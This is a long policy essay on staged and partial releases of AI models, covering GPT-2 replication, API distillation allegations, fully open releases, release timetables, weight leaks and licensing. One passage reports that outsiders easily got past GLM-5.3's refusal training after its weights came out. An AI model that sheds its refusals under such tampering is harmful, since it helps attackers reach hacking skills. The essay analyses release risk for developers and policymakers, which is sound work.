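In 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of its language model GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, a group at Brown University published a copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They wrote that two master's students with no experience of language modelling could replicate many of OpenAI's results.

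The Brown students relied heavily on other people's releases. They took most of their code and settings from Grover, a similar model that another group had published. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-2's training text came from web pages linked on Reddit, but had said little about how it cleaned them. The students found the links in an existing archive of Reddit posts, adapted someone else's program to download the pages, and wrote their own cleaning rules. Grover and the archive reduced the engineering, failed experiments and data work, and OpenAI had no control over either.

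The copy's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was similar to the original's on most of the datasets the group tried. This is good evidence that the two models have similar general ability, but not that they behave alike. Gokaslan and colleagues couldn't establish whether their cleaning rules matched OpenAI's, and their attempts to ask OpenAI's researchers about the model and its tests failed.

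Engineering was a bigger obstacle for others. In the attempt described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the documentation and error messages for Google's chips and software constantly caused trouble. Such obstacles shrink as people publish better tools. In May 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) described how Andrej Karpathy's short training program could rebuild the smallest GPT-2 on eight rented chips. A model 12 times as large, about the size of the one OpenAI withheld, would cost roughly $240 to train on the same text, though it would normally need more text. The developer should therefore date any estimate of what a copy would cost and repeat the estimate before each later release.

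In 2021 OpenAI published the weights of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, but not the 400 million pairs of pictures and captions it was trained on. LAION built a replacement dataset, LAION-400M, by collecting pairs from Common Crawl and using the released CLIP model to discard those whose captions didn't fit the pictures. The OpenCLIP project then wrote training code and trained a model on this dataset. The model correctly labelled about 63% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test it hadn't been trained on, roughly matching OpenAI's model of the same size.

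OpenAI kept its own data private, so researchers still couldn't study what CLIP had learned from. This matters to a developer judging whether withholding a part has worked, because a substitute is enough for a rival that wants a similar model but not for a researcher who wants to explain the original's behaviour.

### Copying a model through its API

Even if a developer publishes no files, others can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The copier sends the model questions, keeps the good answers and fine-tunes another model on them. The copier avoids much of the data work and some of the failed experiments, but still needs a base model to train.

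AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights on answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages. Reuters adds that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

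In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made far larger allegations in their advisory on *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, often using resellers that hid who sent them. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

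China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), writing for the state-run *Global Times*, reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li also complained that the agencies had given no evidence. Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears. Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private. At talks in July they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to an American official cited by Reuters, but made no concrete commitments.

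People disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress distillation explains, though few dispute that they use it. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit greater efficiency. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the claims about that model. By contrast, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) describes distillation as plausibly a significant influence and lists it among several kinds of American help, including smuggled chips.

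The agencies' case has weak points. They say DeepSeek distilled other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list of those models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025, eight months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Even without distillation, the figure would be a poor guide to DeepSeek's total spending because it covers only V3's final training. For Olmo 3, the final runs came to about a tenth of the estimated total.

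Distillation is probably only part of the explanation. Dean Ball's doubts about Kimi K3 are somewhat more credible because Ball works for OpenAI, which would benefit from blaming distillation. According to Uren, Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, also thinks that people overstate distillation's effect and that it matters less as training methods change. But distillation can transfer particular skills. In DeepSeek's experiments with a smaller model, training on R1's answers raised the mathematics score much more than reinforcement learning did.

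Releasing a model only through an API protects its weights, but others can still copy some of its skills by training their own models on its answers. The risk is greater if the model shows its full reasoning, because each answer then includes a worked example, and greater still if the paper explains how to select good training examples. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for unusual accounts, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to users suspected of this copying. Altered answers could also ruin the work of an honest researcher who is wrongly suspected, so providers that use them should exempt researchers they have verified.

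### What only a full release allows

The benefits of releasing several parts also depend on which parts are released together. Ai2 published Olmo 3's final weights, checkpoints from every stage, the code for training, data processing and evaluation, the training logs, and the data. The data includes the roughly 6 trillion tokens prepared for pre-training and the pool of 9 trillion from which Ai2 drew them. Ai2 also made samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for groups with less computing power.

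One reinforcement-learning study needs the full set. Researchers had found that some open-weight models improved as much from meaningless rewards as from correct ones. The models may have already seen the test questions, so that almost any further training brought out the answers. Nobody could check this properly because the developers hadn't published the earlier training data. Ettinger and colleagues therefore released a set of reinforcement-learning questions with any overlap with Olmo 3's earlier data removed, together with the code and the model from before this training. Researchers need the earlier data to rule out a leak, and the earlier weights so that they don't have to pay for pre-training themselves.

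Checkpoints also make it much cheaper to change one step in the middle of training. At $2 per chip-hour, pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model cost about $2 million. Mid-training took about a day and a half on 1,024 chips and cost $74,000. A group that wants to test a different mid-training mix can start from Ai2's checkpoint at the end of pre-training and pay only for the later stages. With only the final weights, it could train the model further but couldn't replace the original mid-training.

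Apertus and Marin are fully open for somewhat different purposes. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents a Swiss model, built mainly at EPFL and ETH Zurich, that was designed to comply with the law as well as to be open. Its developers excluded web pages whose owners had opted out of crawling, even if they opted out after the crawl. Outsiders can check this only if they can search the training data. Stanford's Marin project publishes its data and code, and also records its experiments in public as they run, including those that fail. This helps other developers avoid repeating failed experiments, which were the largest part of the cost of Olmo 3.

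Ai2's own researchers did much of the work that shows what a full release allows, including OLMoTrace and *DataDecide*, so this work is weaker evidence of how many outsiders use the full set.

### How capable fully open models are

If a fully open model can't do what researchers want to study, it is less useful to science and also adds less risk. Ettinger and colleagues, using their own collection of tests, compared base models, which have not had post-training. In the table, the first three models are fully open and the last three are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025.

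| Model | Weights | Mathematics | Code | Multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 |
| Marin | 32 billion | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 62.0 | 36.3 | 80.1 |

These scores probably make Olmo 3 look better than it is, because Ai2 used the same collection to guide its development. The gap was wider on tests that Ai2 had set aside until after the release. In mathematics, Olmo 3 trailed Qwen 2.5 by 2.8 points on the main tests and by 11.1 on the one set aside.

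After post-training, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, close to the 80.8% scored by Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size. It trailed Qwen by about ten points on a test of difficult science questions. Qwen 3 32B was itself a mid-sized model in 2025, far smaller than DeepSeek-R1, and by late 2026 the leading open-weight models were far more capable. Someone looking for a model to misuse would have little reason to choose Olmo 3, Apertus or Marin, and these models would also be of little use for studying advanced hacking skills.

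However, the recipe may be more useful than the model. Ai2 developed its methods on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, then quickly applied them to one with 32 billion. A company with more chips could try them on an even larger model. A developer checking a full release should therefore estimate both what the published model can do and what a well-funded group could build with the recipe.

The table below lists common combinations. The entries in the third column can change after the release, because others may publish a substitute for the missing part.

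| What the developer publishes | What it enables | What it still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Copying the method, for groups that can afford training | Using the model or testing it directly |
| Paper and API access | Testing the model from outside; distilling some of its skills | Examining its internal workings; repeating a test after the model's retirement |
| Paper, weights and inference code | Running, examining and fine-tuning the model | Searching the data for test questions; repeating the original training |
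| Paper, weights, inference code and training code | Training new versions by the developer's method | Measuring how the original data shaped the model |
| Paper, training code and training data | Searching the data; building a close copy, for about $4 million in the Olmo 3 example | Using the model without paying for a training run |
| All parts, with checkpoints | Changing one stage of training and repeating the rest | Only what the user can't afford to run; the developer can't stop misuse |

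## Setting the order, audience and conditions of each stage

A developer that has decided about each part still has to choose the order of release. It can cut off API access within minutes, but it can't take back a paper or a file that people have copied. So it should start with access it can withdraw, and publish the weights, training code and data after it has learned from the earlier stages.

The paper is harder to schedule because defenders need its safety findings early, but capable rivals can start copying the model as soon as they read how it works. A developer should set the timetable for the weights before publishing the paper, because publication may determine how long withholding the weights makes a difference.

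The table shows one possible timetable for a model with strong hacking skills.

| Stage | What goes out | To whom | What must be true before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, on the developer's machines | Outside testers and government institutes | Worst-case tests stay below a limit set beforehand |
| 2 | API access with fewer refusals | Vetted defenders | Defenders have repaired the most serious flaws they found |
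| 3 | Results, safety findings and evaluation code; API access with full safeguards | Everyone | New tests on the exact file the developer will publish stay below the limit |
| 4 | Weights and inference code | Everyone | A fresh estimate of what the parts allow together shows no new danger |
| 5 | Training code, delayed details of the method, and shareable data | Everyone | No further stage |

A model doesn't need a staged release if it is no more dangerous than models people can already download. Its developer can run the tests and then publish everything on the same day.

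### Dates and conditions

A date or a piece of evidence can trigger each step. Solaiman describes staged release as happening over a predetermined time, which suggests a schedule. Liang and colleagues wanted both enough time for people to analyse the model and a safety standard it must pass before the general public gets access.

Moonshot AI promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within 12 days of opening the model to users. A deadline like this lets researchers and software companies plan, and everyone can see whether the developer kept its promise. But the deadline stays the same even if the test results are bad.

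Thinking Machines Lab lists monitored API access, fine-tuning on the provider's machines and access for vetted defenders as possible stages. At each step, it would have the developer choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

A vague condition can be worse than a date, though, because the developer can declare it met whenever that is convenient, or never. A developer can combine the two by naming an earliest release date, a condition, and a later date by which it will explain itself if the condition isn't met. For example, it could promise to release the weights no earlier than 1 March, and only once an outside tester has confirmed that the model stays below a certain limit. If the tester hasn't confirmed this by 1 June, the developer would publish an explanation that day.

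### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It had trained the model in four sizes and published them from smallest to largest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes this process in detail.

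| Month in 2019 | What OpenAI released | What it still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| February | The paper and the model with 124 million weights | The three larger models and the training data |
| May | The model with 355 million weights, and sample texts from all four sizes | The two largest models and most of the data |
| August | The model with 774 million weights, and a first report on the staged release | The largest model and most of the data |
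| November | The model with 1.5 billion weights, an updated report, and code for detecting GPT-2's text | Most of the data |

During the wait, OpenAI gave four outside groups early access to the larger models. Each group received a model under a non-commercial agreement, generated text through a secure interface, or did both. Researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable fake news stories from the models and tested how credible they seemed. Readers rated stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger models about 75% of the time, close to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. A second study, which did not hand-pick its text, also found a smaller difference between the two largest models than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. These results were useful evidence for the last step because they suggested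 that the largest model would add little for someone who already had the next largest.

OpenAI also worked on detecting machine-written text, and its best detector recognised the largest model's output with about 95% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most of the posts a detector flags could be written by people if machine-written posts are rare. Suppose one in 100 posts on a website comes from GPT-2 and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flags 495 written by people, so about five in six flagged posts are false alarms.

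Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the model quickly learned to produce text consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text.

OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model partly because it had seen little misuse. On the public forums it monitored, most people discussing misuse lacked the skill to carry it out, and the discussion had declined by May. It conceded that state-backed groups would be much harder to observe. It also no longer thought secrecy could protect the largest model, since it had already described GPT-2 and published smaller versions, and motivated people could make their own. Two students at Brown University had done so before November.

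### What critics said about GPT-2

Some researchers thought the delay did more for OpenAI's reputation than for safety. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia, complained in February that OpenAI was hyping the model, spreading fear and hindering reproducible science. The team behind Grover, a similar model that generates fake news, argued that publishing large generators would help defenders, because they had found that Grover was good at detecting its own output.

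The waiting period produced some evidence against the Grover team's argument. OpenAI's best detector used RoBERTa, a model that doesn't generate text, and did better than a detector built from a GPT-2 model of the same size. The RoBERTa detector needed samples of GPT-2's writing to learn from, which OpenAI had published in May. So defenders could get much of what they needed from sample texts, without the weights.

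A better criticism is that OpenAI may not have based each step of GPT-2's release on evidence. The four releases came roughly three months apart, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have named in advance any finding that would have stopped the next one. Solaiman and colleagues called for principled ways of weighing harms against benefits because they had found this so hard. They admit that before the announcement OpenAI didn't know how soon other laboratories would publish similar models, and that it mostly couldn't find out how far others had got with copying GPT-2, so it couldn't estimate how long a delay would matter.

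Still, the nine months produced reports, data and a detector that other people could use. OpenAI's main practical problem was that every partnership took extensive negotiation, so only four groups took part. OpenAI suggested vetting researchers once and letting them use several models under the same terms.

### Choosing who gets access first

Liang and colleagues divide the audience into three groups, from narrowest to widest: trusted colleagues, people who answer a public call and get the developer's approval, and the general public. They consider the second group particularly important. It can include critics and specialists the developer has never met.

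A developer that picks its own early testers has reasons to pick unsuitable ones, and a tester who depends on the developer for future access may hesitate to publish embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access.

Liang and colleagues developed a similar idea in 2022. Their foundation models review board would include people from universities, companies and civil society, and would work in five steps:

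1. The developer posts a call for proposals, saying which models are available and which research it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, with the goals, the kind of access and computing power needed, and a plan for handling ethical and security risks.
3. At least three reviewers assess it, including the developer. They can question the researcher and negotiate a different kind of access.
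4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the parts requested.

The board would judge one researcher's plan for one model, which is easier than judging openness in general. Liang and colleagues hoped that norms would emerge from many such decisions. The developer could still overrule the board, but the public would know. This would put some pressure on a company that kept turning away its critics, though perhaps not much on one that didn't mind the publicity.

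Nobody appears to have set up such a board. In 2026, Anthropic chose the defenders who could use Claude Mythos Preview, and Z.ai chose its own security partners. DeepSeek's ethics committee belongs to the company and decides whether to publish weights, not which researchers get early access. Government institutes test some models before release but don't handle requests from academics. Developers may see little benefit in sharing the choice.

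A developer can adopt much of the proposal without waiting for the rest of the industry. It can issue a public call, publish its criteria, appoint outside reviewers and report how often it overruled them.

### How the LLaMA leak broke the middle ring

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It offered the weights to researchers who applied, and decided each application individually. On 3 March somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies but couldn't stop people from sharing the files. Within days, programmers had got the smallest model running on ordinary laptops.

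Meta had planned a stage limited to approved researchers, but the model was public after a week. That ended Meta's chance to learn from those researchers before everyone else had the model. The application form may have kept out some people with bad intentions, but one person with the files was enough to make the form irrelevant.

In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

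Because an approved user could leak the weights as soon as they download them, a developer should finish its worst-case tests before the first approved download. If it isn't yet willing to accept public release, it should have researchers use the weights on its own machines rather than download them. Marking each approved copy could help the developer identify who leaked it and might deter some people, but it wouldn't undo the leak.

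### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work, instead of selling general access (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*).

How long the head start lasted depends on which rival counts. By 23 June, 77 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had a hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that beat even the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The security company Aisle also claimed to beat Mythos in several tests. But criminals couldn't simply download GPT-5.5-Cyber, as they could GLM-5.3 from 28 August, 143 days after the announcement. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic treated GLM-5.3 as the end of the head start.

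The defenders therefore had a little under five months, which is within the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI estimated in July. A company that planned in April using the older estimate of six to ten months would have expected at least another month. Anyone who plans a head start should allow for the lag to shrink.

The defenders found an impressive total of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but that total doesn't measure how many were repaired. Chmura expected more attacks on known flaws that users haven't patched, so finding a flaw may not protect anyone for some time. Axios noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, so some of the benefit would have come without Glasswing, though probably more slowly.

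### What changed during GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and immediately offered it through a subscription. The company planned to publish the weights within two weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). The weights came out on 28 August, exactly two weeks later. KIberblick reported that the announced date had passed by then, which conflicts with SiliconANGLE's account.

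When Z.ai published the weights, it said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home, which reported no results. Z.ai's download page doesn't describe the evaluation or list any changes to the model. It lists the same scores on two hacking benchmarks that Z.ai announced on 14 August. Z.ai may have reprinted the old figures, so the matching scores don't prove that the weights were unchanged, but the company reported no reduction in hacking skill. KIberblick concluded that outsiders couldn't judge what the delay had achieved.

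ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training goes with the weights, since the screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service. When outsiders tested the refusal training in September and October, they got past it easily or met no refusals. If Z.ai strengthened the published model's safeguards during the two weeks, it didn't strengthen them enough to prevent this.

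The delay could also have given software makers time to fix flaws. Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. The flaws had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years. Z.ai set up a public ledger to track them, and at launch it had disclosed 53 and kept the details of the other 2,383 private, according to baeke.info (2026). Software makers may already have fixed some of those 2,383. If they had fixed none, they would have needed to repair about 170 a day to finish before anyone could download the model and look for the same flaws.

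### When a delay is long enough

A delay is useful if it gives somebody time to finish all or most of a worthwhile task before the next stage. Solaiman says that serious research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, and that staged releases have no standard length.

A short technical test can take less than two weeks. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model jointly in the interval, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. The model never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of 41 tasks that involved attacking real software. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on 20 tasks on average, according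 to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Repairing software takes longer. Suppose software makers start with GLM-5.3's 2,383 undisclosed flaws and repair a tenth of the remaining flaws each week (an invented rate). About 1,930 would be left after two weeks, and about 290 after 20 weeks, roughly the length of the Mythos Preview head start. Repairing 90% of them would take 22 weeks. On these assumptions, Z.ai's delay was long enough to test the model but far too short for most of the repairs.

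A developer can't always choose the longer delay, because a competitor may publish a similar model first. Thinking Machines Lab adds that the stages have to move quickly enough that defenders' findings stay relevant. If the repairs need 22 weeks and a comparable model is likely to appear in 10, the developer should give defenders access earlier, before the public launch, and have them start with the flaws that would do the most damage.

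### Telling a real gate from a publicity measure

When a company calls its model too dangerous to publish, it also advertises how powerful the model is, though the warning may still be true. Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, but one day's share price can't show what the company intended.

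It is more useful to look at what came out of the wait.

| Model | Length of wait | What outsiders learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Nine months for the largest model | Partners' findings, two versions of a report, and tools for detecting the model's text |
| Mythos Preview | No public weights | That defenders had found more than 10,000 flaws |
| Kimi K3 | 11 days planned before the weights | The results of a test by two governments |
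| GLM-5.3 | 14 days before the weights | That Z.ai had carried out more safety checks, but not what they found |

A gate is real only if the model could have failed it. The developer should be able to show that it wrote down beforehand what result would stop the next stage, and that someone outside the company saw the actual result. None of these four cases clearly meets both requirements. Kimi K3 comes close to meeting the second, since the institutes published their findings, but it isn't clear that a bad result would have stopped Moonshot AI from going ahead.

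People waited two weeks for GLM-5.3's weights. A researcher at Concordia AI said this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay with safety, and saw it as a sign of more sophisticated risk management. Concordia AI later wrote a safety framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral observer. Still, the precedent makes it easier for the next company to wait. Z.ai could have made a much stronger case by publishing the tests it ran, the results before and after the two weeks, and the limit it used.

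### Looking after a release

Liang and colleagues recommend that developers maintain their models like software, so work would continue after the last stage. This is fairly simple for an API, because the provider can notify its customers and correct the model for all of them. Before retiring a model, the provider should give researchers enough warning to finish their experiments.

Published weights spread much further. People downloaded GLM-5.3 from its Hugging Face page about 410,000 times in one month, though the count may include repeat downloads by the same users. The page also linked to three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. KIberblick found that one group, Unsloth, began offering compressed copies on the day the weights came out. If Z.ai discovered a serious fault, it would have to reach the people using all these versions, most of whom never registered with the company.

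A developer can make it easier to warn users about faults by setting up a mailing list and a page of known problems before it publishes the weights, and by asking people who share altered versions to link to both. In each notice, the developer should say which versions have the fault, how serious it is and what users should do. People should be able to report ordinary failures in public, but the developer also needs a private channel for reports that would help an attacker, such as descriptions of a reliable way round the safeguards. It has to make sure someone reads both kinds of report and answers within a stated time.

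Corrected weights need a new version number. If the developer replaces the old file without saying so, two researchers can test what they think is the same model and get different results. The developer should normally keep the old version available, with a warning, so that people can check earlier experiments. If the old version has a dangerous fault, the developer should instead remove it from its own page and offer it to researchers on request, even though copies will survive elsewhere.

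Papers also need correcting when later work changes their findings. An early version of OpenAI's report on GPT-2 said that the 774-million-parameter model sometimes produced better text than the largest one. Later work found that the largest model was generally better. OpenAI explained the change in the November version, so anyone who had used the earlier finding to judge the risk of the final release could see that it had been revised.

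## Choosing licences and meeting legal duties for each part

A developer that publishes a file also has to decide what people may do with it. Without a licence, others can download the file but usually have no permission to change or share it. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face had no licence. The law also requires some disclosures.

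### Why one licence rarely fits every part

A release contains text, software and data, and the standard licences each suit one of these. White and colleagues recommend licences along these lines:

| Part | Suitable licence | What it lets people do |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY 4.0) | Copy, translate and build on the text, with credit |
| Code | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Run, change, share and sell the programs |
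| Weights | A data licence, such as CDLA-Permissive-2.0 | Use, change and share the numbers |
| Training data | A data licence or Creative Commons licence | Use whatever rights the developer itself holds |

Many developers apply their software licence to the weights too. White and colleagues object that weights are data, and that most permissive software licences don't mention data or the right to change and share it. They worry that a developer could use this gap to demand royalties once its model becomes popular, though they call this an untested grey area.

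It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training algorithm sets them. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on this in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, but asks developers to state explicitly that the weights are free for everyone. A developer that prefers a software licence can make it much clearer that the licence covers the weights by naming them in it. For example, Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 defines "Software" to include weights, settings files and code, according to noze.it's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026).

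Training data is harder to license because a developer can grant only the rights it owns. It can let others use its selection and labels, but an open licence on a collection of web pages doesn't replace permission from the people who wrote them. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* lists privacy law, copyright, patents and secrets among the obstacles to distributing large datasets across borders.

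### Permissive licences and licences with conditions

BigScience published BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that forbids certain uses, including giving medical advice, spreading false information to harm people, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who shares BLOOM or a modified version has to pass on the same restrictions. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 also forbade certain uses, and it protected Meta's business by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission and barring everyone from using the model's outputs to improve a rival language model. White and colleagues don't count either licence as open source.

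Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta have since switched to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while leading Chinese developers have added conditions to theirs. In January 2026, Moonshot AI's "modified MIT" licence for Kimi K2.5 required very successful products to display the model's name, as Willison noted. By July, large hosting businesses needed a separate agreement with Moonshot to use Kimi K3.

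| Model | Main condition on commercial use |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, and most of DeepSeek's open-weight models | None beyond keeping the MIT notice |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models need an agreement with Moonshot if revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
| MiniMax M3 | Companies above a revenue threshold need an agreement, and some uses are forbidden |
| GLM-5.3 | Companies that sell access to models must pass a security review if revenue exceeds $10 billion in 12 months |

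Z.ai used the plain MIT licence up to GLM-5.2. It kept most of that text for GLM-5.3 and added the security review. Businesses that let customers run or fine-tune the model with real control over it must pass this review before using the model for any commercial purpose. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works, subject only to the word "reasonably". Companies that build the model into a product for end users or only pass requests to another host are exempt.

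For example, a cloud company with revenue of $50 billion would need a review before it could rent out GLM-5.3. A start-up renting out the model wouldn't need one, and neither would a bank with $50 billion in revenue if it used the model only in its own app. Brand and Lambert point out that the threshold includes the revenue of a company's "affiliates", a term the licence doesn't define, so a small host with a very large shareholder can't be sure whether it needs a review.

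The review is poorly targeted as a protection against misuse because it covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams and can cut off a customer. It doesn't cover a small host that monitors nobody, or a criminal who runs the weights privately, since that isn't a hosting business. The review might help if Z.ai used it to make large hosts watch for attacks, but the licence leaves that choice to Z.ai.

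### What a licence can stop once files are public

Licences work best on companies with lawyers and a reputation to lose. Drug companies seem to have taken Google DeepMind's non-commercial terms for AlphaFold 3 seriously, since several that wanted such a model backed OpenFold3 instead.

A licence is much less effective against people the developer can't identify or sue. Llama's terms forbade military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta said this use was unauthorised. If copyright doesn't protect weights, a developer may have to rely on its licence as a contract, but people who downloaded LLaMA through the link leaked on 4chan never agreed to a contract with Meta.

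Restrictions also get lost as files spread. White and colleagues describe people who fine-tune a restricted model and publish the result under Apache 2.0, although they have no right to lift the original restrictions. A company that downloads such a version may be breaking the original terms without knowing they exist.

A developer cannot easily tighten a permissive licence later. Z.ai could put new conditions on GLM-5.3, but anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 can keep using it under the MIT licence.

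A developer shouldn't publish weights that it considers safe only if everyone obeys the licence. If it considers them safe even if some users break it, a standard permissive licence is usually better than a custom one because users already understand it.

### The Open Source AI Definition and its compromise on data

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source software, published version 1.0 of its definition of open source AI. The definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer has to provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and what the definition calls "data information".

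Data information is a compromise, because it doesn't always include the data. The developer must describe everything it used in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". OSI divides the data into four classes:

- Open data, which others may copy and pass on. The developer has to share it.
- Public data, which people can inspect for as long as it stays online. The developer has to say where it is.
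- Obtainable data, which others can get, perhaps for a fee. The developer has to say where.
- Unshareable data, such as medical records. The developer has to describe its content, how it was collected and how it was processed.

OSI argues that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, since the law often lets developers train on data they can't share. A hospital could never publish its patients' records, for example, but it could describe them so that another hospital could build a dataset with the same structure. The volunteers who helped write the definition also judged that training and data-processing code is more important than the data for modifying a system.

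Critics reply that a model isn't open source unless its data is public too. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports their argument that, without the data, outsiders can't fully reproduce the model or check its security. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) welcomed a clear statement of what isn't open source, but called the data requirements contentious. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, founder of the software company Percona, objected to a single standard as a "one size fits all" approach and wanted a spectrum instead.

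Data information is fairly useful to people who want to build on a model, as the rebuilding of CLIP from a substitute dataset suggests, but it is of little use to people who want to check one. Thiel could not have found the illegal images in LAION-5B from a description of the dataset, however careful.

The definition also relies on developers to be honest about which data they can't share, because OSI doesn't review individual systems. Volunteers tested some models against it during drafting. Five passed, including Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence, while Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. OSI says these results aren't certifications.

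### The Model Openness Framework

White and colleagues separate two things that people often confuse. Completeness is how many parts a developer has released, and openness is whether their licences let people use them freely. Their Model Openness Framework lists 17 components, two of them optional, and sorts releases into three classes:

- Class III, "open model": the architecture, final weights, a technical report, test results, a model card (a short guide to the model) and a data card (a summary of its data).
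- Class II, "open tooling": everything in Class III, plus the training, inference and evaluation code, the test data and supporting software.
- Class I, "open science": everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the training data, the code that processed it and checkpoints from during training.

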